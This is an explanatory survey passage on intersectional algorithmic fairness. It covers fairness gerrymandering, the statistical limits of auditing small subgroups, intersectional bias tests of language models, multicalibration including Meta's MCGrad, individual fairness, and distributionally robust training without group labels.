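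The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw analysed the ruling in 1989, in the article that introduced the term "intersectionality" for the way racism, sexism and other forms of disadvantage combine in people's lives. *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner et al., 2025) summarises the contradiction she found. Courts held that Black women's experience was too specific to count as discrimination against women or against Black people, but also refused to treat Black women as a "special class". Crenshaw compared the plaintiffs to someone standing at a crossroads, where traffic from either road, or both, can injure them.

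US courts have since become more receptive to claims that combine race and sex. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), an appeals court accepted that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women. But many software audits still compare women with men and Black people with white people without checking results for Black women separately.

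### Parity on each attribute

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example of what an audit can miss when it checks race and gender separately. Suppose a population contains 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women, and a classifier accepts only the Black men and white women. The acceptance rate is 50% for Black people, white people, men and women, so the audit finds no disparity, even though the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man.

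| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Black and white together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can accept people at equal rates across races and across genders, yet accept no Black women and no white men. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen by accident, and they found milder cases when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

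How badly Black women can fare depends on the overall acceptance rate. If half of Black applicants are women and a lender approves a share p of all Black applicants, then

approval rate of Black women = 2p − approval rate of Black men

Suppose half of a lender's Black applicants are women, and let p be the approval rate for all Black applicants. The rate for Black men cannot exceed 100%, so the rate for Black women is at least 2p − 1. If the lender approves 90% of Black applicants, it must approve at least 80% of Black women. If it approves 60%, the rate for Black women could be as low as 20%. Parity on single attributes therefore gives some protection when a system accepts nearly everyone, but much less when it accepts around half.

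The best-known example of a gap at an intersection of categories comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, reports that the programs were wrong about 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with 1.7% to 7.1% of lighter-skinned women and 0.7% to 12.0% of darker-skinned men.

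All three programs did worse on women and on darker-skinned people, so a check by gender alone or by skin colour alone would have found a problem. But it would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women by averaging their results with those of people the programs classified well. It could also have misled anyone trying to fix the problem. One program was wrong about only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, so adding more photographs of darker-skinned people in general might have done little for darker-skinned women.

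### How many groups there are

The obvious remedy is to list the combinations. With d attributes of two values each, there are 2^d full combinations, such as "Black woman over 60". A group can also leave some attributes open. "Women over 60", for example, includes women of any race. Each attribute then has three options (either value, or open), which gives 3^d descriptions. One of these leaves every attribute open and covers the whole population, so 3^d − 1 groups remain.

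The table shows what happens to a sample of 10,000 people if they are spread evenly over the full combinations. The last column is the usual 95% margin of error for a group whose measured approval rate is 50%, calculated as

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the approval rate and n is the number of people in the group.

| Attributes | Full combinations | Groups, counting open attributes | People per full combination | Margin of error |
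|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2,500 | ±2.0 points |
| 4 | 16 | 80 | 625 | ±3.9 points |
| 6 | 64 | 728 | 156 | ±7.8 points |
| 8 | 256 | 6,560 | 39 | ±15.7 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,048 | 10 | ±31 points |

With eight attributes, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 66%. Even if the lender treated all 256 groups identically, about 13 would have rates outside the margin by chance, and an auditor would see these as false alarms.

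Real groups are less even in size, which leaves even fewer people in minority groups. If three independent attributes each apply to 10% of people, only about 10 people in a sample of 10,000 will have all three. Many attributes also have more than two values. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a plausible list for Europe of three two-valued attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Even without age, this list produces 2,592 groups, which would average fewer than four people each in the same sample.

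Developers often drop small groups from the data or merge them into one general "protected" category, according to *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021). Both practices can hide a badly treated group. It is more honest to report what the data cannot settle. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) proposes calculating the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in a group of a given size. Groups below a certain size fall into what he calls a "no-power zone", where the audit could not detect unfairness even if it existed, so a clean result is no evidence that the system treats them fairly.

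Auditors do not always need to check all 3^d − 1 groups separately. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proposes a criterion for full combinations that also holds when some attributes are left open. It limits the ratio between any two groups' rates:

e^(−ε) ≤ rate of one group ÷ rate of another ≤ e^ε

where ε sets how much inequality to tolerate, and zero means none. The approval rate for women is an average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, so if those rates are all close together, the averages must be too. The reverse doesn't hold, as the example from Kearns and colleagues shows.

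Combining listed categories produces more groups, but they all come from the same few attributes. A developer who lists race, sex, age and nationality can compare 80 groups without comparing disabled people with non-disabled people.

### Debiasing for combinations

Measuring combinations is one use for a longer list, and another is to correct a model for them. Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, tested whether this works better than correcting for each attribute separately. They trained classifiers to recognise hate speech in about 23,000 tweets whose authors' gender, age, race and location were known, each recorded with two values. They listed the groups in three ways:

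- 8 single groups, such as women
- 16 full combinations, such as white women in the United States above the median age
- all 80 overlapping groups, which include both of these and everything between

The study used each list with INLP, which removes directions from the model's vectors, and with constrained training, which limits the gaps between groups. A group's gap is the difference between the share of its hateful tweets that the classifier caught and the share of all hateful tweets it caught. The study measured the results on all 80 groups, whichever list a method had used.

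Because stronger corrections usually reduce accuracy, the researchers used separate development data to pick the fairest version of each model that lost no more than 5% or 10% of its F1 score. The table shows the gaps on new tweets, in percentage points.

| Method | Groups listed | Average gap, 5% limit | Largest gap, 5% limit | Average gap, 10% limit | Largest gap, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
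| None | None | 10.2 | 33.8 | 10.2 | 33.8 |
| INLP | Single | 7.9 | 33.3 | 7.6 | 24.2 |
| INLP | Full combinations | 8.3 | 31.2 | 6.4 | 25.8 |
| INLP | Overlapping | 8.6 | 45.3 | 5.4 | 19.9 |
| Constrained training | Single | 4.8 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 27.4 |
| Constrained training | Full combinations | 6.3 | 25.4 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| Constrained training | Overlapping | 5.9 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 15.0 |

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that listing combinations helped INLP more than it helped constrained training. The average gaps under the 10% limit support this, since overlapping groups lowered INLP's average gap from 7.6 points to 5.4 but raised constrained training's from 3.1 to 4.7. The largest gaps suggest the opposite. Overlapping groups cut constrained training's largest gap by over 40% at both limits, but under the 5% limit, INLP's largest gap with overlapping groups was bigger than the untreated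 model's.

The largest gap matters more here, because listing combinations is meant to protect the group that an average hides. It is also noisier, since it may depend on a few hateful tweets from one small group. With one dataset and such small groups, the comparison cannot establish which method gains more in general.

A second test used short biographies of nurses and surgeons, with gender and the wealth of the person's country as the attributes. Constrained training did best with single groups. Under the 5% limit, its largest gap was 13.4 points with single groups and 17.0 with overlapping ones. Only 2.5% of the nurses came from outside wealthy countries, so the model had few examples of male nurses from poorer countries to learn from, even when that combination was listed.

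INLP also worked poorly with long lists because it removes one direction per classifier. With 80 groups, it removed 80 dimensions in every round. After four rounds, it had removed 320 dimensions and the hate speech classifier's performance collapsed. Subramanian and colleagues avoided this by removing, in each round, only the main direction that the 80 classifiers had in common. This preserved more of the model's accuracy, but a direction specific to one small group may survive.

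### Combinations in language models

Tests of language models can use invented examples where there are too few real people in a combined category. In *HINTER*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) changed words describing race, gender or body type in real legal documents and film reviews, first one attribute at a time and then two together. They counted a change in the model's answer as bias. GPT-3.5 still labelled one review negative when "British" became "Pakistani" or when "people" became "trans women", but labelled it positive when both changed.

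An audit needs to test attributes both singly and in combination. Across 18 models, 14.6% of the double swaps changed the answer. In 16.6% of those cases, neither swap had changed it alone, so testing only single attributes would have missed the problem. Testing only combinations would also have missed some problems, because 11,705 of the 70,630 single swaps that changed an answer (about 17%) had no counterpart among the double swaps.

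Some of these changes may have little to do with prejudice. A double swap alters more of the text than a single one, and an unstable model may change its answer after any edit. When GPT-3.5 labeled European laws from a list of 100 topics, 91% of double swaps changed its answer. When it labeled film reviews as positive or negative, 7% did. Prejudice alone probably doesn't explain so large a difference. The models tested, which also included Llama 2 and BERT, are also old.

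Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, checked for this kind of instability. Their benchmark, ComFair, pairs existing test questions about one attribute with 479,066 copies that add other attributes. In one question, a woman who is good at science wants to study maths, while a man wants to switch from computer science to film. When asked who wants to study a technical subject, a model correctly chose the woman. When the same question described both people as Asian, the model chose the man, although the added word gave no reason to change the answer.

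The tests covered ten models from 2024 and 2025. Adding an attribute corrected some answers and made others wrong. On questions about whether a text contained gender bias, adding "Black" changed 17% of GPT-5-mini's correct answers to wrong ones and 52% of its wrong answers to correct ones. Adding "white" lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 score on these questions from 0.50 to 0.39, while adding "Black" raised it to 0.67. Models may have learned to recognise bias from examples that more often involve Black people, but the tests do not establish the cause.

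To test whether any extra word would have the same effect, Zhang and colleagues added the neutral word "standing" instead. In a task where models chose the less biased of several options, "standing" lowered the average F1 score of five models by 0.008, while "white" raised it by 0.025 and "Black" by 0.102. The words for race clearly mattered for three of the models, but "Black" affected the other two, both versions of Qwen3, no more than "standing" did. Zhang and colleagues warn that their artificial sentences cannot show how often such errors affect real people, or that models generally treat people with several disadvantages worse.

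In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) tested six models on questions from the BBQ bias benchmark that combined race with social class. When the text contained the answer, every model was 10 to 18 points more accurate if that answer fitted a stereotype. But they kept only questions in which the two people differed in both attributes, such as a Latino taxi driver and a white dentist, so a mistake in favour of the dentist could come from a bias about race, about class or about the combination. Separating these explanations would also require questions about Latino dentists and white taxi drivers.

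The ratio criterion also caused problems for combined groups. If a model gives one group no favourable answers and another group a few, the ratio has no upper limit, however small the real difference. This happened for five of the six models on the ambiguous questions about race and class, because they mostly answered "unknown", as they should. The criterion therefore gave some of the most cautious models its worst possible result.

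### Whether to keep splitting

Kong argues that anyone who seeks parity between combined groups faces a dilemma. If they consider every possible group, they must keep splitting until each group is a single person. Thirty binary attributes make over a billion combinations. If they stop earlier, they choose some groups and leave out others, which is the problem that listing combinations was supposed to solve.

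Kong gives the example of a hiring program that learns from a company's past employees. Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities did well there, while Asian men with US citizenship and degrees from West Coast universities did not, so the program favours the first group. Kong asks whether the second group now needs protection or whether its poor record is a coincidence, and the idea of parity gives no way to decide.

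One approach is to stop dividing groups when they become too small to measure. Kearns and colleagues do roughly this, requiring fairness only across large groups that a computer can identify, and they develop algorithms to search for violations among them. This cutoff may not be neutral. Kong objects that a group may be small in the data because of the discrimination it faces. Other groups are missing from the data entirely, such as non-binary travellers whom an airport scanner flags as a risk because its operator can choose only "male" or "female".

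The dilemma is less severe if the choice of groups can rest on reasons, even disputed ones. Social salience, the test Lippert-Rasmussen uses, gives a reason to check Asian women before West Coast graduates, because being an Asian woman affects how people are treated in many areas of life. Kong is right that such reasons are political and that relying on them can leave people out. That is a reason to review the list regularly and let those affected challenge it, but some stopping points are still better than others.

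Himmelreich and colleagues help by separating the moral question from the statistical one. They do not offer a rule for when to stop splitting, but they set out three conditions that any measure of fairness for small groups should meet:

- Minimal justice: the standard must not be lower for disadvantaged groups.
- Consistent conceptualisation: the measure must apply one idea of fairness throughout, without exempting some people.
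- Incentive compatibility: a developer must not be able to improve the score by collecting less data about a group or by making predictions known to be wrong.

The measure used by Kearns and colleagues fails the first of these, according to Himmelreich and colleagues, because it multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. If the limit is 0.01, the result for a group that makes up less than 1% of people can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about every member. The measure also discourages data collection. A 70-point gap counts as 0.007 when a group makes up 1% of the data but as 0.14 when it makes up 20%, so a developer could make the model appear fairer by leaving the group underrepresented.

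As an alternative, they ask whether the model is good enough for each group instead of whether it is equally good for all. The developer sets a minimum accuracy, c, and calculates a range for each group:

measured accuracy ± 1.64 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ n)

An "optimist" assumes the model is fair and rejects it only if at least one group's whole range lies below c. A "pessimist" assumes the model is unfair and accepts it only if every group's whole range lies above c. The table applies both tests to three invented groups, with c at 70%.

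| People in the group | Measured accuracy | Range | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 72.8% to 77.2% | Accepts | Accepts |
| 100 | 75% | 67.9% to 82.1% | Accepts | Does not accept |
| 20 | 55% | 36.8% to 73.2% | Accepts | Does not accept |

The optimist's test passes a model that is wrong about 9 of the 20 people in the smallest group. The pessimist's test is better for groups with a history of discrimination, because it makes the developer responsible for the missing evidence. It also suggests how far an auditor can usefully split the data. A model with a measured accuracy of 75% on a group passes only if the group has about 200 members or more. A sample of 10,000 divided into equal groups has enough people for the 32 combinations of five two-valued attributes, but not for the 64 combinations of six.

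That limit applies to a single sample, and a developer can respond by collecting more data, though Himmelreich and colleagues add that privacy may be a good reason not to. The calculation also does not account for the false alarms and false reassurances that come from testing many groups at once, and the formula fails for very small groups. If a group has one member and the model is right about that person, the estimated uncertainty is zero and the group passes. An auditor therefore also needs a minimum group size and should report smaller groups as untested.

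### What equal rates leave out

Black feminists developed intersectionality to describe how racism, sexism and poverty work together. Kong argues that researchers lose sight of those causes when they reduce intersectionality to parity between combinations of attributes. Better statistics cannot answer this objection. Mirsch and colleagues agree with Kong and argue that some systems should not be deployed at all.

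In her later work on domestic violence, Crenshaw found that services designed around white middle-class women often failed women of colour, who might also face poverty, racist employers, a lack of childcare or a lack of translated information. Counting the women who used a shelter could show that few were poor Asian immigrants, but it wouldn't explain what kept others away.

Equal rates may also preserve an unequal situation. Kong imagines a philosophy department that receives applications from 30 white men and 3 Black women, in a field with very few Black women. If it admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman. Kong argues that fairness may require a higher admission rate for Black women, perhaps close to 100%. Others would object that this treats individual applicants unequally because of their race, which the US Supreme Court has largely barred universities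 from doing since 2023. Even if the department admitted all three Black women, it would still admit more than three times as many white men. The larger problem is that so few Black women applied, and comparing admission rates cannot show this.

This objection shows that parity between combined groups is not enough, but Kong herself still calls it a step forward. In the General Motors case, a count by race and sex together would have shown that the company had hired no Black women before 1964. Understanding why Black women later lost their jobs also required knowing that the company dismissed its newest workers first. A court that checked only whether the company applied this rule equally to everyone would have found nothing wrong.

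In *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025) try to turn the broader view into advice for developers. They drew 206 recommendations from 63 papers and discussed them with 27 people who had worked on AI projects. They advise developers to work with other disciplines, give affected communities a share in decisions and examine who has power over the system. They describe a Black woman whom the police singled out because of her race, and ask whether she would care that a face recognition program made errors equally often for every group if she had no practical way to contest a mistake.

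## Fairness over families of subgroups and over individuals

When there are many attributes, a developer cannot list every combination of them. Kearns and colleagues instead choose the attributes and a rule for combining them, then have a program search the resulting groups for the one a classifier treats worst.

### Groups defined by a rule

A subgroup family is the set of all groups that a rule can define from recorded attributes. Each group corresponds to a function g, which takes a person's protected attributes and returns 1 if the person belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. One rule allows any combination of listed values, such as Black women or women over 60. Kearns and colleagues give Facebook's 2017 policy as an example. Another rule gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weighted values and includes everyone whose total passes a threshold. The weights can take any value, so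 this rule defines far more groups than anyone could list.

A family of subgroups can't usefully include every conceivable group, because a critic could always take the people a classifier misclassified and define them as a group afterwards. The rule that defines each group has to be simple enough that a gap found in the data is likely to reappear among new people.

For each group, the measure of unfairness is

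violation(g) = share of people in g × |approval rate of g − overall approval rate|

The classifier passes if no group's violation exceeds a limit, γ. Another version compares false positive rates instead. In that version, the first factor for a lender is the share of all applicants who belong to g and would default.

### What weighting by size allows

Multiplying a group's gap by its share of the sample prevents false alarms. In the previous section's sample of 10,000 people, a group of ten had a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Multiplied by the group's 0.1% share, that is about 0.0003, so chance error in a tiny group will not make a classifier fail the test. But severe mistreatment of a tiny group will not make it fail either, which is why Himmelreich and colleagues object to the measure. The largest gap that passes is γ divided by the group's share, as the table shows for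 γ = 0.01.

| Group's share of applicants | Largest gap that passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 4% | 25 points |
| 2% | 50 points |
| 1% | 100 points |

A lender that approves half of its applicants could refuse everyone in the 2% group and still pass.

The search also favours large groups. In the earlier audit with two genders, the lender approved 25% of its 40 non-binary applicants and 58.6% of all 1,000 applicants. Multiplying the group's share of applicants by the gap in approval rates gives a violation of 0.04 × 0.336 = 0.013. A 3-point gap for half the applicants gives 0.015, so the program would report that larger group first. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* makes the same objection, that a small minority is unlikely ever to be identified as the most unfairly treated group.

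A developer could protect small groups by lowering γ to 0.001, which would catch any gap over 10 points in a group that makes up 1% of applicants. But that would also limit the gap for a group that makes up half the applicants to 0.2 points, and in a sample of 10,000, chance alone often produces larger gaps. Collecting extra records on small groups and testing them separately would work better, though someone would first have to choose those groups.

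### Why the search is difficult

Checking one subgroup is easy, but checking a huge family of them one at a time takes too long. The alternative is to treat the search as a prediction problem, using a program to predict the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes.

Suppose a lender approves half of its applicants. One group makes up 20% of them and has an approval rate of 30%, so the rate for everyone else is 55%. Someone who guesses "refused" for members of the group and "approved" for everyone else will be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The group's violation is its share of applicants times the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate, or 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The gain in accuracy is 0.08, twice the violation. This relationship holds for any group when the lender approves half of all applicants, so the group with the largest violation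 is also the one whose membership best predicts the decisions.

Computer scientists call this kind of problem weak agnostic learning. The task is to find a rule of a given type that beats guessing, even if no rule of that type fits the data well. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always do this, even for rules as simple as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a subgroup family is equally hard.

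Learning methods often work well on problems that are hard in the worst case, so an auditor can use ordinary ones, such as regression, to search for mistreated groups. Anyone can check a group the search finds by calculating its approval rate, but a mistreated group may still exist even if the search finds none.

### The learner and the auditor

Kearns and colleagues train a fair classifier through a game between two programs, a learner that trains classifiers and an auditor that looks for groups those classifiers treat unfairly.

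1. The game starts with a classifier and no penalties.
2. In each round, the auditor pools the classifiers from all earlier rounds and searches for the group with the largest violation. If the violation exceeds γ, the auditor sets a penalty for that group.
3. In the same round, the learner averages the penalties from all earlier rounds. It then trains a new classifier to minimise its errors plus those penalties. If a group had too many false positives, each new one in that group costs more, and one outside it costs slightly less.
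4. After many rounds, the finished system picks one of the accumulated classifiers at random for each decision.

The averages matter because correcting unfairness toward one group can harm another. A learner that responded only to the latest penalty could switch back and forth between two unfair classifiers.

The method of Agarwal and colleagues, described earlier, also adjusts penalties over many rounds, but it keeps a separate penalty for every listed group. In the game, the auditor only has to find the worst group in each round. Kearns and colleagues prove that a slower version of the game gets close to the most accurate fair classifier in a manageable number of steps if both programs solve their own problems perfectly. The simpler version above, which they used in their experiment, has a guarantee only if it runs forever.

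### Predicting crime in 1,994 communities

The experiment used Communities and Crime, a public dataset with 122 features of 1,994 US communities from the 1990s. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. Kearns and colleagues treated 18 features as protected, including the percentage of residents of each race, average incomes by race, the racial make-up of the police and the share of residents who did not speak English well. The family contained every group that a weighted sum of these 18 features could define. They used the false positive version of the measure.

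Most runs settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The most accurate classifiers were wrong about 12% of communities, with a largest detected violation of 0.025. If low-crime communities in the worst-treated group made up 10% of the data, that group's false positive rate would be 25 percentage points away from the average. Removing all detected unfairness raised the error to about 21%. Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30% of the time, so this increase erased half of the classifier's improvement over that trivial prediction. Intermediate settings reduced the violation while increasing the error less.

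All these figures come from the training data, so errors and violations could be larger in new communities. The records also describe places instead of people, and the 18 attributes are mostly about race. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that other features, such as those about gender, arguably deserved protection too.

The same researchers tested the method on four datasets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018). They report large gains in fairness with mild losses of accuracy, so the accuracy lost in making the crime data classifier completely fair may not be typical. They also found that classifiers trained to be fair on each attribute separately still treated some subgroups substantially unfairly.

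### Multicalibration

Parity can reduce accuracy because it requires similar rates even for groups whose outcomes differ. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) instead requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a family. If a lender's scores are calibrated, 40% of the people with a score of 0.40 repay. A lender whose scores are calibrated for a whole community can still give everyone in it the same low score, including those who would certainly repay.

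Multicalibration requires calibration within every group S in the family, at every score v:

|average chance of repaying among members of S with score v − v| ≤ α

where α is the tolerance. The formal definition exempts a small fraction of each group, because some scores will have too few people to check.

The correction loop works as follows.

1. Developers start with any set of scores, such as 0.5 for everyone, and sort them into narrow bands.
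2. For each group and band with enough people, a program compares the average score with the share who repaid.
3. If they differ by more than the tolerance, the program adds the difference to the score of every group member in that band.
4. It repeats the checks until no group needs a correction.

Suppose 200 borrowers have a score of 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.05. Eighty of them repaid, so the scores are calibrated overall, but they are wrong for women over 60.

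| Borrowers | Number | Repaid | Original score | After first correction | After second correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 60 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Everyone else | 150 | 50 (33%) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The first correction adds 0.20 to the women's scores. This leaves only the other 150 borrowers at 0.40, which is now too high, so a second correction lowers their scores. The loop must eventually stop because each correction reduces the total squared error between the scores and people's true chances of repaying by at least a minimum amount, and that total cannot fall below zero. If the repayment rates in the table match those chances, the first correction reduces the total by 50 × 0.20² = 2.

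This is also why multicalibration reduces accuracy very little. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that applying it to an existing model can raise the average squared error by only a small amount, which depends on the tolerance, and that any large change to the scores must improve them.

The data requirement grows slowly with the number of groups. Going from a thousand groups to a million doubles the part of the requirement that depends on their number, although the basic algorithm takes about a thousand times as long. The guarantee covers only groups above a minimum size. For those groups, the tolerance is the same whatever their size, whereas the parity measure's tolerance varies with group size.

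The groups do not have to involve protected attributes. If a lender records when people apply, the late-night applicants discussed earlier can be one of the groups. Multicalibration would stop the lender from underestimating how likely they are to repay, but would allow low scores if they repay less often. The same applies to people whose incomes are low because of past discrimination. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not correct unfair data and that preferential treatment may sometimes be appropriate.

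### Multicalibration at Meta

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method that Meta uses in hundreds of models. Engineers choose features, such as age and country, instead of defining groups. The method trains decision trees on these features and the model's current score to find where the score is wrong. It then corrects the score and repeats until another round would no longer improve predictions on held-out data.

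On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced calibration error in the worst of a large set of automatically generated groups by 56.1% on average, compared with 1.4% for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. On a short list of chosen groups, MCGrad reduced the error by 54% and the older algorithm by 36%, even though only the older algorithm had direct access to that list. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, while the older algorithm took about 5,000.

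Meta then compared MCGrad with a standard method that adjusts all of a model's scores along a single curve. MCGrad did significantly better in live tests on 24 of 27 models, and Meta adopted it for those 24. On a second platform, it improved a common measure of prediction error for 88.7% of 120 models. These results show that a company can use multicalibration on a large scale, usually with a gain in accuracy. Tax and colleagues do not report errors by group for the deployed models, so it is unclear how much any group benefited.

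The researchers report that many engineers struggled to define relevant groups and had no guidelines for doing so. Choosing features is easier, but engineers can do it by copying an earlier list. For the public datasets, the researchers took the protected attributes from standard fairness benchmarks. These attributes include race, gender, age, education and income, but not religion, disability, sexual orientation or caste.

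### Groups that the attributes cannot express

A rule can only combine attributes that someone has recorded and given to the auditor. If two people have the same values for all of those attributes, every group in the family includes both of them or neither, however complicated the rule that defines the group.

Suppose a lender gives an auditor only each applicant's sex and whether they are 60 or over. Each of the four combinations has 250 applicants, 25 of them Dalit. The lender approves 150 people in each combination, none of them Dalit. Every group in the family then has an approval rate of 60% and a violation of zero, but the lender has refused all 100 Dalits. An auditor could not discover this from sex and age alone, even with unlimited data and computing power.

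The lender's model can still treat Dalits differently, because it may use surnames or postcodes that the auditor does not have. In the crime experiment, the learner likewise used all 122 features, while the auditor used only 18.

An auditor given every feature could detect the low approval rate for surnames common among Dalits if the family included groups defined by surname. It would still miss Dalits whose surnames do not reveal their caste. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration may offer no meaningful protection if the recorded attributes are too limited to identify the people whom a model underestimates.

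*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) calculates how bad the errors for an unrecorded group could be when developers have a proxy for it, and shows that correcting errors for the proxy groups lowers this worst case. The remaining error can still be large. Suppose a program that guesses from surnames whether applicants are Dalit is wrong about 3% of them. Even if scores are right on average for the people it labels Dalit, the size-weighted error for real Dalits could be as high as 0.03. If Dalits make up 10% of applicants, their scores could be too low by 30 points on average. The lender also needs a sample with true caste labels to learn the program's error rate.

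### Fairness between individuals

As the groups in a family get smaller, they approach single people, and there are no group averages left to compare. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, compare people directly and require similar people to receive similar outcomes:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d is a measure of how different they are for the task in question. M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for x, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a lender that only approves or refuses, this becomes

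|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 65% and 75%. If they are 1 apart, the condition allows any difference. A fixed cut-off would violate the condition by approving one of two nearly identical applicants and refusing the other, so the chance of approval has to rise gradually. Treating everyone identically always satisfies the condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the decisions that serve the lender best among those that satisfy it.

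The condition does not refer to groups, but the measure d depends on which attributes its designer chooses. Suppose two applicants have the same income and debts, but one has a ten-year credit history and the other, who immigrated last year, has none. If d uses only income and debts, their distance is zero and the lender must give them the same chance of approval. If d also uses credit history and puts them 0.5 apart, the lender may give one of them a chance of approval up to 50 percentage points higher. Whoever designs the measure therefore decides how far the lender may disadvantage recent immigrants, perhaps without thinking about them.

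Choosing a similarity measure is in one respect safer than choosing protected attributes, because the measure forbids every difference in treatment that it does not explicitly permit, rather than only differences based on listed attributes. If the measure used only income and debts, the lender could not refuse a Dalit applicant while approving someone else with the same finances, even if nobody had recorded or thought about caste. Individual fairness can therefore protect groups that a subgroup family would miss.

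That protection depends on which differences between people the measure counts. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) warns against the simplest approach, which treats people as similar if all their non-sensitive attributes match. Two people with different postcodes would then count as different, even though postcodes can correlate closely with ethnicity.

Even a measure based on relevant facts can leave a whole group worse off. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up 10% of the population. A measure based on credit scores places 90% of them in a low-score cluster, along with an equal number from the majority. A lender could show everyone in that cluster a hostile advertisement to drive them away. It would lose most of the minority but only a tenth of the majority, and would still satisfy the condition because it treats people within each cluster alike.

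One remedy requires parity between the minority and everyone else, and relaxes the similarity condition between members of the two groups. Another changes the distances so that the strongest members of the minority count as similar to the strongest members of the majority, on the view that scores can understate the ability of people who have had fewer opportunities. Both remedies require someone to name the minority and record who belongs to it.

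Dwork and colleagues say that obtaining the similarity measure is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it be public and open to revision. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that people who count as similar in one context may not in another, so a measure for loans might not work for hiring. Publishing the measure would at least let immigrants see that credit history counts against them and object.

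*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to judge a small sample of pairs instead of writing a formula. It concedes that a sample cannot guarantee fairness for every pair, so it aims for a weaker guarantee. The experts' judgements would depend on what they know about each person. An expert comparing two CVs might count a two-year employment gap in one of them as a relevant difference without knowing that the applicant spent those years in hospital.

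## Training for the worst-off without group labels

To define a similarity measure or a family of subgroups, someone must decide which facts about people matter. Other training methods start from the model's errors. If a model performs poorly on a group, members of that group should be overrepresented among its errors, so giving errors extra weight in training should help the group even if nobody has named it.

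Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to an unlisted group. A model is wrong about 40 of them and about 45 of the other 900. Ordinary training counts everyone equally, so the group has 10% of the weight. If training counted only the errors, the group would have 47% of the weight (40 of 85). The table also shows gentler versions, which keep everyone in the data but count each error several times. In the last column, the records contain the wrong answer for 60 people outside the group whom the model gets right, so training treats them as errors too.

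| Weights in training | Group's share, correct records | Group's share, 60 others mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts once | 10% | 10% |
| Errors count 5 times | 19% | 16% |
| Errors count 20 times | 33% | 23% |
| Only errors count | 47% | 28% |

Every version gives more weight in training to the group, but also to many people outside it. Even when the records are correct, more than half of the errors involve people outside the group.

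### The worst loss over any large group

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst case among many reweighted versions of the data. It addresses services that companies retrain on their users' data. If a speech recogniser handles an accent badly, people with that accent stop using it, the next training set contains fewer of them, and the next version handles the accent even worse. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, one group had almost no users left.

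The objective is

minimise over models: the largest average loss on any Q with D(Q, P) ≤ (1/α − 1)²

The loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. P is the original data, Q is a reweighted version of it, and D (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the weights in Q are from equal. The developer sets α, the smallest share of the population a group can make up and still be covered.

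This covers unnamed groups because every group corresponds to one of the reweighted versions of the data. For a group that makes up 10% of the data, that version gives its members ten times their normal weight and everyone else none. With α = 0.1, the limit on D is 81, which allows the version for any group that makes up at least 10% of the data, so no such group can have a higher average loss than the worst case that training minimises.

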